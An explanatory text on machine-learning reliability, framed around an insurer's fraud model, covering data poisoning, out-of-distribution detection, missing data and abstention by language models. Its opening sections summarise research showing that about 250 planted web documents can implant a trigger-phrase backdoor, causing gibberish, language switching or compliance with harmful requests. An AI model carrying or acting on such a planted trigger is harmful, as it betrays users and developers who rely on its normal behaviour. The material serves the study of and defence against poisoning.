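Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change what a model learns. These examples often create a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A fraudster might file many small, honest claims that share an odd phrase, wait for the insurer to train on them, and then use the phrase in a large fraudulent claim.

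Attackers can plant text in a language model's training data because much of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. The largest models train on so much text that even a small share would be impractical to plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and larger models got proportionally more text. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

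The attack worked on models of every size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In smaller experiments, the team made a model switch from English to German, and later made already trained models comply with harmful requests. Again, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data.

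In Huber's model, by contrast, the damage depends on the share ε of contaminated data, so adding clean data helps. The difference probably arises because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response. For the same reason, an ordinary test set may not reveal the response.

The figure of 250 documents may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one may need more examples. The largest model in the study is also small by current standards. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it is to get them past a developer's filters. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples.

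Defences include filtering the training data and trying to remove a backdoor from the finished model. Testers measure defences by the attack success rate that remains, or by how well they rank planted examples above clean ones. Sharma and colleagues reviewed 35 published defences against poisoning and other threats, and found gaps in the reproducibility of their results. They put 11 of the defences into a common test system and tried about 700 combinations. A defence's effect depended on the stage at which they applied it and on its order among the others. An insurer that filters its data and also trains against altered inputs therefore has to test the two together.

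### Blur, noise and smoke

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "covariate shift" for changes to an input that leave the right answer the same, such as blurring a photograph of a roof. It uses "semantic shift" for inputs from a class absent from the model's training data, where every answer the model can give is wrong.

The best-known test of corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to ImageNet's test photographs at five levels of severity. A model's score for each kind of corruption is

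corruption error = (sum of its error rates at the five levels) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five levels)

If a model gets 30% of foggy pictures wrong on average and AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 60% wrong, the model's corruption error for fog is 50%. The overall score is the average of the 15 corruption errors. The corruptions are public and fixed, so developers can train on similar ones.

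Researchers disagree about whether a system should tolerate corrupted inputs or flag them. Li and colleagues generally prefer tolerance. They warn against outlier exposure, which trains a model to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated pictures. In their tests, it improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes by over 10%.

Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, argue that detecting outliers can matter more in medicine, where privacy rules often keep training sets small and models may not learn to handle unusual inputs. Their examples include smoke in surgical videos and brain scans from a different scanner. Both positions can be right, because the choice depends on whether the model stays accurate on such inputs. If the insurer's model reads lightly blurred photographs as well as sharp ones, flagging the blurred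 ones wastes staff time, but it should pass heavily blurred photographs to a person if its accuracy drops sharply on them.

### How a detector decides that an input is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector scores how normal each input looks and accepts those that score above a threshold. The simplest score is the model's highest class probability. If the fraud model rates a claim 97% likely to be honest, the claim scores 0.97. A claim rated 55% likely to be honest scores 0.55 and may need a person to review it.

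Other detectors use distance. Just before its output, a neural network has turned the input into a list of numbers, its features. The detector compares the features z of a new input with the average μ for each class in the training data, often using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If they vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A feature five standard deviations from the average contributes 25, compared with 1 for a feature one standard deviation away. The score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class.

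Developers rarely have examples of the outliers their system will meet, so they usually set the detector's threshold with normal data, often so that it accepts 95% of that data. The standard measure is then the share of outliers that the detector accepts. Researchers call this the false positive rate at 95%. "Positive" here means "accepted as normal", so a false positive is a missed outlier. This is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the insurer's fraud test, where a false positive was an honest claim that the model flagged.

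Li and colleagues measured this rate for 14 image models trained on ImageNet. Detectors based on the models' confidence accepted over 60% of outliers on average.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. Suppose 10,000 inputs include 10 outliers, and a detector catches 8 of them, misses 2, and wrongly flags 5% of the normal inputs. It raises about 500 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If staff spend ten minutes on each alarm, they will need about 85 hours to find the eight outliers.

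The area under the ROC curve doesn't depend on how common outliers are, so a high value doesn't rule out this problem. The insurer could raise the acceptance rate to 99.9% and get only about ten false alarms, but the detector would probably catch fewer outliers, and the rate at 95% doesn't show how many fewer.

### Does success on one kind of outlier carry over?

OpenOOD, the usual collection of tests for these detectors, uses everyday photographs and sorts outliers by how much they differ from the normal data. Near outliers are new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and far outliers differ in both content and style. Gutbrod and colleagues tried 24 detectors on 14 sets of medical images and found that the best methods for photographs were likely to be poor choices for medicine.

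Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, added factory images of almonds, wheat and other foods, and compared 23 detectors, including PRISM, their own. These are ROC areas for five of them, where 0.5 is chance:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Medical images | Factory images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
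| Highest class probability | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.578 | 0.731 |
| FeatNorm | 0.933 | 0.734 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| GRAM | 0.918 | 0.856 | 0.751 | 0.976 |
| MDSEns | 0.918 | 0.544 | 0.984 | 0.938 |
| PRISM | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.949 | 0.966 |

FeatNorm ranked second of the 23 detectors on CIFAR-10, but it did worse than chance on factory images because it tended to rate foreign objects as more normal than the food. MDSEns was the best detector for medical images but barely better than guessing on ImageNet. It measures distances at several depths in the network and learns from sample outliers how much weight to give each depth. The best weights depended on the sample, with early layers most useful for some medical outliers and late layers most useful for ImageNet.

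PRISM avoids this step. It joins features from all depths into one list and finds the main patterns of variation in the normal data. It scores an input by multiplying its distance within those patterns by the amount that the patterns can't account for, so it needs no sample outliers. In its developers' own comparison, it had the best average by almost five points. When set to accept 95% of normal inputs, it still let through about 36% of the outliers for ImageNet, 21% for medical images and 14% for factory images. The setting the developers chose had the lowest average rate of missed outliers on these same tests, although other settings came close.

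A detector's success also depends on how developers trained the model underneath it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The kind of outlier explained 34% of the variation in ROC area. The pairing of detector and training method explained another 21%, far more than either did alone. Several detectors performed best or nearly best on the standard version, probably because their developers had designed and tested them on it.

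Outlier detection improved with model accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly. A company that retrains its model to make it more accurate therefore has to test its outlier detector again.

Outliers that differ more from the normal data are often easier to detect, but not always. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses a model trained on pictures and text, separated handwritten digits from CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly. With ImageNet as the normal data, it accepted 18% of texture images as normal. In the comparison with factory images, some detectors based on a model's raw output scores got worse as the outliers became more extreme.

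Faulty tests can also distort results. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested an outlier detector for scanned documents and found a ROC area of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as outliers, but memos were in both the model's training data and the data that defined "normal" for the detector, so the detector was right to accept them. With memos removed from training, the same test gave 0.911. Balachandran then checked 24 standard pairs of datasets for signs of the same fault. The check flagged only one pair, apparently because its classes are very similar.

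Even when a detector works well, an insurer can't tell from a low score whether a claim needs a correction, a better photograph or an expert on cranes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared the scores that several detectors gave to attacked images, flipped images, butterflies and handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. The detectors separated all of these from normal images fairly well, but the scores for different kinds of outlier overlapped heavily.

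### When detection is impossible

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether any method could learn to detect outliers from normal data alone. They call detection learnable if a method, given enough normal examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest error rate its type of model can achieve. The method must do this for every combination of normal data and outliers under consideration, and for any share of outliers in use. They proved that no method can do this if the combinations are unrestricted.

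The main obstacle is that some outliers look like normal claims. Suppose a model can't distinguish 20% of normal claims from 50% of outliers, but classifies all other claims correctly, and a share α of all claims are outliers. Accepting the ambiguous claims gives an error rate of 0.5α, and refusing them gives 0.2(1 − α). If 1% of claims are outliers, the error rate is 0.5% for accepting and 19.8% for refusing. If 90% are outliers, the rates are 45% and 2%. Accepting has the lower error rate only when α is below about 29%. The training data contain no outliers, so they provide no information about α, and collecting more of the same data wouldn't help determine which choice is better.

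Outlier detection can be impossible to learn even when outliers and normal inputs don't overlap. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and a gap could contain either outliers or normal inputs that haven't turned up yet. Fang and colleagues proved that models of limited flexibility can't learn detection in this case if they can accept infinitely many different inputs. Ordinary fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

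Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the impossibility results to the area under the ROC curve, so the problem isn't just the choice of threshold. They advise against expecting one method to work everywhere.

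These theorems don't rule out detection in particular settings. Fang and colleagues show that it is learnable in some restricted cases, including images whose content and style clearly differ from the normal data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) confirms that a lack of overlap between normal inputs and outliers isn't enough, even with no limit on the type of model. But it also shows that detection is learnable in further cases, such as when every outlier is more than some known distance τ from every possible normal input. The detector can then refuse any input that isn't within τ of a training example. It will never accept an outlier, and it will wrongly refuse fewer and fewer normal inputs as the training examples fill the space of normal inputs.

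Covering the feature space may take an enormous number of examples. Two features, each divided into ten steps, give 100 cells to cover, and twenty features give 10²⁰. The insurer also can't assume a gap between fraudulent and normal claims, because fraudsters try to make their claims look normal. It has more reason to assume a gap when somebody sends a claim for a boat to a model trained on houses.

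### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make the more practical criticism that distance-based and confidence-based detectors don't directly measure what a user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance-based detector measures whether the input's features are unusual, and a confidence-based one measures whether the model is unsure which class to choose. Either measurement can be wrong about the distribution, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes.

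In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. It could tell cats from trucks without learning any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the distance-based detector scored 0.537, hardly better than chance. A model can also be uncertain about a normal input, such as an ImageNet photograph that contains several objects and so fits several labels. Confidence-based detectors separated such photographs from real outliers with an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.6.

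The team trained a simple classifier on labelled normal inputs and outliers to see how much information the features contained. Even this classifier made errors on the hardest outliers. Ordinary detectors did considerably worse, partly because they gave weight to features that were irrelevant to those outliers. Choosing the most useful features raised the distance-based score by more than ten points on average, but features chosen for one set of outliers worked less well on others, so choosing the best ones requires knowing in advance which outliers will occur.

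The common remedies do not solve this problem. Training a group of models on more normal data makes them agree more closely, so their disagreement becomes a weaker sign of outliers. Larger models do better, but the largest in the study still had over 5% error that no detector using its features could remove. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. The team trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

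Models that estimate how probable an input is under the distribution of normal data can also be unreliable at detecting outliers. Whether an input is an outlier depends on the ratio p(x | outlier) / p(x | normal), and these models estimate only the denominator. In one study, making a model of ImageNet features fit the normal data less well steadily improved its detection of outliers.

Many users arguably need to know only whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, not where the input came from, and the model's confidence is often a good guide to whether it is wrong. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, the highest class probability separated correct from incorrect answers on normal images with a ROC area of 0.85. GRAM, one of the more dependable outlier detectors, scored 0.50 on this task. An insurer that wants to send doubtful claims to staff might reasonably prefer to use the class probability,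 even though it confuses hard claims with unfamiliar ones. However, this wouldn't help with the crane claim if the model is confidently wrong about it.

Another reply is that the limits Li and colleagues measured apply to the features in a network's last layers. PRISM's results suggest that earlier layers contain useful information that most detectors ignore. This weakens the claim that a certain amount of error is unavoidable, but PRISM still misses more than a third of the outliers for ImageNet.

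Balachandran considers the faulty memo test a separate problem from the one the criticism describes, because removing a class from training fixes the test. The results of the sound tests supported the criticism. Across 19 of them, a classifier with access to labelled outliers scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without that access matched it.

Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, and that an "anything else" class can work if its examples resemble the outliers that later arrive. The insurer could have collected claims for boats, caravans and shops and trained its model to pass them to staff, but it would have had no reason to include a crane.

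## Missing data

The insurer's model makes more errors on claims with blank fields, but how many more depends largely on why the fields are blank. A customer may have skipped a question by accident or left out a number that would have looked suspicious.

The usual way to classify the reasons data go missing comes from a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Before then, researchers commonly assumed that values went missing entirely by chance, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018). Let X be all the values in a record, X_obs the recorded values, and R the pattern of missing values. *Still More Shades of Null* (2024) illustrates the three mechanisms in this classification with job applicants whose salaries are missing.

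Salaries are missing completely at random if the chance of a blank has nothing to do with the data, as when an office loses some of them through clerical errors:

P(R | X) = P(R)

They are missing at random if the chance depends only on recorded values. For example, applicants with little experience might withhold their salaries more often, but the form records their experience:

P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs)

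They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among people with the same recorded values. Applicants with low salaries might withhold them in the hope of a better offer:

P(R | X) ≠ P(R | X_obs)

The name "missing at random" is confusing because the blanks are random only among people whose recorded values match. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, found that statisticians also use the term in two senses. The first concerns only the blanks that actually occurred, and the second concerns every pattern of blanks that could have occurred. Two statisticians once disagreed about whether a dataset with no blanks was missing at random because they were using different senses. The second, stronger sense is the useful one for reliability, since a system in use will receive patterns of blanks that the training data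 didn't contain.

### One missing income

Suppose five customers earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110 thousand pounds, an average of 50. If the top earner leaves the income field blank, the other four average 35. Filling the blank with 35 makes the table look complete but leaves the average 15 thousand pounds too low. The standard deviation also falls from about 32 to 10, which makes the customers' incomes look much more alike than they are.

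If a clerk had lost one of the five incomes by chance, the remaining four would average from 35 to 57.5, depending on which was lost. These errors cancel out over many repetitions and would be small in a large dataset. The error from top earners hiding their incomes stays the same however many customers the insurer adds.

The second mechanism lies between these cases. Suppose 100 managers earn 80 on average and 100 clerks earn 30, so the overall average is 55. Half the managers, regardless of what they earn, leave their income blank. The average of the recorded incomes is then 46.7, because managers are underrepresented. But the form records people's jobs, so the insurer can fill in each missing income with 80, the average for the managers who answered, which brings the overall average back to 55.

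### Why the data can't settle the mechanism

This repair works only if the managers who didn't answer earn about as much as those who did. If those who didn't answer earn 120 on average, the true overall average is 65. The insurer's forms would be the same in both cases, with 50 managers' incomes averaging 80 and 50 blanks.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that this is a general problem. Any model of the values and the blanks together can be split into two factors:

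f(observed, missing, R) = f(observed, R) × f(missing | observed, R)

A model of incomplete data can be split into two factors. The first describes the recorded values and the pattern of blanks, and the data provide information only about this factor. The second describes the missing values, given the recorded values and the pattern of blanks, and it comes entirely from the statistician's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace the second factor with one in which the pattern of blanks makes no difference once the recorded values are known. The new model treats values as missing at random and fits the recorded data exactly as well as the original. A test can therefore distinguish between values missing at random and values missing not at random only if the statistician first assumes something about the missing values, such as that incomes follow a particular distribution.

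The first mechanism is easier to rule out. If managers leave the income field blank more often than clerks do, the blanks aren't completely random. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in 398 public census tables by using the other columns to predict which entries would be blank. It measured success by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either is low. F1 was above 0.9 for 91% of the more than 1,100 columns with gaps. This is strong evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two mechanisms. Some of the blanks may also be questions that didn't apply, such as a child's wage.

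To learn more, the insurer needs information from outside the forms. It could phone a sample of the managers who didn't answer, or it could assume they earn 10%, 25% or 50% more than those who did, recalculate its results and see whether any decision changes.

An overall average can be right even when the guesses for individual people are wrong. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) studies a condition weaker than missing at random, in which the errors for different patterns of missing values cancel out. In one example, a value is +1 for half of all people but for three quarters of those with a particular pattern of missing values. Methods that assume missing at random still estimate the overall distribution correctly, although they would guess +1 too rarely for that group. Such errors may be acceptable in a survey, but they matter to an insurer, who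 has to decide each claim separately.

### Dropping, filling and flagging

The simplest remedy is to drop every record that has a blank. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) notes that this is generally justified only if values are missing completely at random. Dropping records can also waste a lot of data. If each of 20 fields is blank 5% of the time, independently of the others, only about 36% of records are complete (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). An insurer can drop incomplete claims from its training data, but it still has to process new claims that have blanks.

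Imputation means filling a missing value with an estimate. Single imputation puts one number in each gap, such as the column's average or the average of the most similar records. More elaborate methods start with rough guesses, predict each column's missing values from the other columns, and repeat until the estimates stabilize. MissForest, a common choice, makes these predictions with a collection of decision trees. Developers have to fit these methods on the training data alone and apply them unchanged to the test data. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) found that some published comparisons had fitted the imputation on both sets, which leaks information from the test data into training.

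Once a guess is in the table, later calculations treat it as a fact. Multiple imputation, also due to Rubin, keeps track of the uncertainty. As *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Missing Value Imputation Algorithms* (2013) explains, it draws each missing value at random from a suitable distribution, and does so several times to produce several completed datasets. The statistician analyses each dataset separately and combines the results. Suppose five versions give average incomes of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, each with a standard error of 3. The combined estimate is 50, and its variance is

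T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the average variance within the versions, here 9. B is the variance between their estimates, here 2.5, and m is the number of versions. T is therefore 12, and the standard error rises from 3 to about 3.5. The method doesn't help if the distribution is wrong. If the top earner's income is missing, draws based on the other four would all be too low, and the standard error would not reflect this bias.

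A developer can also add a missingness indicator, a column that contains 1 where the original value was blank and 0 elsewhere. If the insurer fills a blank income with 35 and sets the indicator to 1, the model can treat this 35 differently from a recorded income of 35.

Some models accept missing values directly. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, sorts claims with questions such as "is the amount above £8,000?" A claim with no amount can follow either branch or get its own, and training picks the option that gives the smallest error.

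### Good predictions from poor guesses

*What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with enough data, better guesses for the missing values need not lead to better predictions. For almost any smooth rule for filling gaps, a sufficiently flexible model trained on the completed data approaches the best possible predictions from the incomplete data. The theorem holds for all three missing-data mechanisms and any number of incomplete columns.

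Filled-in values usually reveal where the blanks were. If an insurer fills every missing income with the average, £43,217.62, hardly any real customer will have exactly that income, so a flexible model can learn to treat the number as a code for "blank" and respond to it separately. Values filled in by more elaborate rules can also be identified. With three columns, complete records can lie anywhere in a three-dimensional space, but records missing only the third value all lie on a surface once it is filled in, because the rule calculates it from the other two. Different patterns of blanks almost always give different surfaces, so the model can learn a different response for each.

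However, the theorem requires a lot of data. Twenty columns allow about a million patterns of blanks, and the best response may change abruptly from one pattern to the next. Filling the blanks with the best guesses doesn't remove this difficulty. Suppose 40% of claims above £10,000 are fraudulent and none of the smaller ones are, and a claim with a blank amount is equally likely to be for £4,000 or £14,000. The best single guess, measured by average squared error, is £9,000. A model that treats £9,000 as the actual amount will put the chance of fraud at zero, when it is really 20%.

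Le Morvan and Varoquaux measured how much better guesses for missing values improve predictions in practice. In 19 datasets where the task is to predict a number, they deleted each input value with a probability of 20% or 50%. They tested every combination of four ways of filling the gaps and three kinds of model, with and without missing-value indicators, on ten random splits of the data. They scored both the guesses and the predictions by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average.

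Raising the R² of the imputed values by 0.1 typically raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less. With XGBoost, the strongest model, and half the values missing, switching from the worst imputation method to the best raised the R² of the imputed values by about 0.3 but that of the predictions by only about 0.0075. The gain was even smaller when a value's chance of being deleted depended on the value itself.

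Indicators helped even though values were deleted completely at random, so which values were missing gave no information about the answer. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suspect that indicators make the abrupt jumps easier to learn. When they shuffled the indicators within each record, which preserved the number of missing values but hid which ones were missing, predictions got worse or, for XGBoost, stayed the same.

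A simple model is less able to compensate for poor guesses. *Simple Imputation Rules for Prediction with Missing Data* (2021) examines a linear model with one incomplete column. If values are missing at random, the best number to fill in is the column's average. If the highest values are missing, the best number is the average of those missing values, which for the five customers would be 110 rather than 35. The developer never sees those values, but can find a suitable number by choosing the one that gives the best predictions of the outcomes. A more powerful model can partly make up for a wrong number, but it needs many more training examples.

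An insurer that only wants to predict fraud can therefore start by filling gaps with average values and adding indicators that mark which values were missing. It needs better estimates of the missing values if it uses the completed table for something else, such as estimating customers' incomes or explaining to a customer why it refused a claim.

### When a blank is a clue

If doctors order a blood test only for the 20% of patients who worry them, and 10% of those patients die compared with 1% of the others, a model that predicts deaths can learn a good deal from a missing result alone. The blank indicates that a doctor examined the patient and wasn't worried. Zhu and colleagues mention medical records in which a "low-risk" flag suppresses lab tests and also correlates with insurance status, so a blank may reflect a patient's finances as well as their health.

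If the laboratory then closes for a week, nobody gets the test, and the model assigns every patient a 1% risk. The true average is 2.8% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%), and the risk for patients who worry their doctors is still 10%. The model fails because the hospital stopped testing, even though the patients and the link between their health and their chance of dying are unchanged.

Arif Khan and colleagues call such a change "missingness shift". Filling in the blanks doesn't protect against it, because a flexible model can detect filled-in values and learn what they indicated in the training data. The 2021 theorem doesn't protect against it either, because the best prediction when a value is missing depends on why values go missing, and the model was trained on data where the reasons were different.

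Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026), in *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, tested how classifiers cope when the share of missing values changes after training. They trained classifiers on 36 datasets with 10% or 30% of the values missing, then tested them with 10% to 70% missing. With five conventional methods of filling the gaps, the classifiers kept only 69% to 70% of the accuracy they had with complete data. For a classifier that is 80% accurate with complete data on two equally common classes, keeping 70% of that accuracy means being right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

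Their own method kept 82%. It starts with a conventional guess and trains a network to adjust it in whatever direction improves the classification, with a penalty for moving too far. The table compares it with the conventional method that turned out best in each case:

| Missing in training | Missing in testing | Average difference in accuracy | Cases in which the new method won |
|---|---|---|---|
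| 10% | 30% | −1.5 points | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | +12.4 points | 74% |
| 10% | 70% | +8.7 points | 67% |
| 30% | 10% | −1.5 points | 26% |
| 30% | 50% | +14.3 points | 82% |
| 30% | 70% | +10.6 points | 82% |

The new method helped when many more values were missing in testing than in training, and slightly hurt otherwise. When gaps were random in training, it was 17.8 points better if the gaps in testing depended on the missing values themselves, but 1.3 points worse if they depended on recorded values. In a larger test on 98 datasets, with no change between training and testing, it performed about as well as filling each gap with the column's average. Anyone choosing the method would therefore need to know which change to expect.

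Salvador and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the guesses only weakly predicted the accuracy of the classifier. Rankings by the two measures had a correlation of 0.16 in one set of experiments and 0.32 in another.

Another approach is to stop the model from using which values are missing to predict the outcome, because that link may not last. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) trains a method of this kind, StableMiss, on data with half the values missing and tests it with 10% to 90% missing. When the share stayed at half, StableMiss did slightly better than a specialised network on two of four kinds of artificial data and slightly worse on the other two, so the protection did little harm to performance there. It could do more harm in a hospital where which values are missing is among the best clues available.

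### Deleting values to test a system

Testers usually delete values from complete data so that they know the true values. Random deletion is the easiest method. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes studies with more varied designs. One compared six ways of filling gaps on 69 datasets under all three missing-data mechanisms. Another used ten datasets with 10% to 80% of the values missing for reasons related to the values themselves. In that study, predicting each column from the others in turn worked best in most cases, while neural networks showed promise at the higher rates.

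Arif Khan and colleagues built a test suite, Shades-of-Null, around more realistic patterns of missing data. In its diabetes dataset, for instance, people with a family history of the disease leave that question blank 25% of the time, and others 5%. They compared 15 ways of handling missing values on seven datasets from areas such as lending, hiring and health, with six types of model, in 29,736 runs. Three scenarios use the same missingness mechanism in training and testing, six use a different one in each, and one mixes all three mechanisms. No method was best in every case. Dropping incomplete records did the most harm on small datasets, where it lowered F1 by up to 0.1.

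The suite also measures effects that may not show up in an average. If older women withhold their salaries because they expect discrimination, filling the gaps as though the salaries were missing at random could push the estimates for this group down further. Filled-in values can also make decisions arbitrary. If an applicant applies twice for the same job and the software fills in a different salary each time, the two applications may get different decisions.

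People chose the patterns in Shades-of-Null by hand, so there may be worse ones that nobody thought of. SAVAGE, the system that Zhu and colleagues created, searches for them. It considers rules such as "delete the income of self-employed people under 30" and works as follows:

1. Try each column on its own as the condition for deleting values. Tune the range of values that triggers a deletion, and how often it does so, to make the trained model as bad as possible.
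2. Keep the most harmful rules and add a second column to each.
3. Repeat until the rules stop getting more harmful or reach a maximum length.

The search treats gap-filling and training together as a black box, as in an attack where the attacker can only submit inputs. The user can limit the share of records affected and exclude rules that seem unrealistic.

In tests by Zhu and colleagues, deleting fewer than 10% of the values in a single column lowered the area under the ROC curve by more than 0.05 for most methods on most of the four datasets. Deleting 30% usually lowered it by more than 0.15. Random trials understated the worst case, as they did with altered images. With up to half the records affected and the gaps filled with average values, the worst of 100 randomly chosen sets of columns left the area at 0.80, while the search lowered it to 0.39, which means the model ranked cases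 worse than guessing would.

On the diabetes data, the model had an F1 of 0.95 when no values were missing. When 10% of the records had missing values, F1 fell to 0.88 under the pattern from Shades-of-Null and to 0.81 under the one SAVAGE found. At 30%, F1 was 0.87 under the Shades-of-Null pattern and 0.36 under SAVAGE's, which deleted values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice.

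Much of the difference probably arises because this rule uses the answer that the model is supposed to predict, while the patterns in Shades-of-Null don't. Zhu and colleagues defend such rules as realistic, and in some settings they are. Fraudsters, for example, have more reason than honest customers to leave fields blank. In other settings, people fill in the form long before anyone knows the outcome, so a blank can be related to the outcome only through some other factor. The figure of 0.36 shows how bad the results could be if the rule applied, and someone who knows how the data were collected has to judge whether it could.

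SAVAGE also undermined the guarantee of conformal prediction, which gives a range instead of a single number and is meant to ensure that the range contains the true value with a chosen probability. With that probability set to 95%, the ranges from a version designed to cope with missing values contained the true value 95% of the time on complete data, but only 89% of the time after SAVAGE deleted about a fifth of the values in one column. The guarantee depends on the blanks being unrelated to the outcome once the recorded values are taken into account, and SAVAGE broke that condition.

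These attacks affect only the training data. The insurer also needs to know what a fraudster could gain by leaving fields blank on a new claim. If the form has 12 optional fields and a fraudster may leave one, two or three blank, there are 298 ways to do it. Staff can try all of them on each of the 160 frauds that the model caught, a total of 47,680 runs, and count the frauds that it still catches every time. Unlike a test with altered images, this gives the exact worst case for those claims. If too many frauds get through, the insurer can make the most useful fields compulsory.

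### Losing a whole input

Many systems combine several sources of data. A driverless car may use cameras, radar and a laser scanner, and the insurer's model may take the weather from one company and vehicle records from another. When one source fails, all the values it supplies disappear together, often for every case until somebody repairs the source. Deleting scattered values at random is a poor test of how a system handles such a failure.

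Testers can switch off each source in turn, and then each combination. With four sources, there are 15 ways to lose at least one. Testers also have to decide what the model receives in place of the missing data. *TabFSBench* (2025), a set of tests for models that use tables, fills a lost column with its average in the training data, or with the most common entry if the column contains categories. It doesn't use zeros because they would add an artificial change. Avoiding zeros makes the comparison between models fairer, but real software sometimes inserts them, so the insurer should test with whatever its own system inserts.

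Missing data sometimes leaves no gap because another value takes its place. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of a job application form that selects "AL", for Alabama, by default. A sensor that freezes and keeps sending its last reading causes the same problem. Missingness indicators and models that accept gaps don't detect these failures, but a separate check on the age of each reading can catch the frozen sensor.

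Developers can prepare a model for missing data by hiding some of its inputs during training. *SHIFT* (2026), which predicts patients' survival from genomic data, was trained with a varying share of its 197 features hidden, then applied to a second group of patients for whom some features were unavailable. It did better than the models that relied on filled-in values. But a simpler network did better when the inputs were cut to a smaller set, so hiding inputs is not always a substitute for choosing ones that will be available.

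The reason for the loss also matters here. A camera is more likely to fail in heavy rain, when radar and human drivers also have more trouble. If testers switch off the camera only in recordings from sunny days, they will probably overestimate how well the car copes without it.

### Questions with a fact missing

With language models, the missing data is often information that the user left out of the request. A customer might ask an insurer's chatbot how much the insurer will pay for a stolen bicycle without mentioning the bicycle's value. The chatbot should ask for the value, or at least decline to give a figure, because a calculation based on an invented value would look the same to the customer as one based on the real value.

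To test whether a model abstains when information is missing, researchers mix questions that have an answer with questions that don't. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, a 2026 paper, uses school mathematics problems from QuestBench that lack information needed to solve them, and pairs them with solvable ones. Both kinds are necessary because a model that always replied "I can't tell" would score perfectly on the unsolvable problems. Testers therefore need to measure how often the model abstains on unanswerable questions and how often it abstains on answerable ones.

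If few customers leave out a necessary fact, an assistant can ask more unnecessary questions than useful ones, just as an outlier detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones when outliers are rare. An insurer would probably accept more unnecessary questions from an assistant that can make payments, because acting on an invented value does more harm than asking.

The broadest test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), evaluated 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Further training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, and worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. One plausible explanation is that nearly all the training problems have solutions, so models get little practice in concluding that a problem has none.

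These models are at least a year and a half old, so their results are a poor guide to current models. The overall score covers questions with missing facts, but also ones that rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or have no known answer. A model could handle these other questions well and still fail to notice that a customer left out a number.

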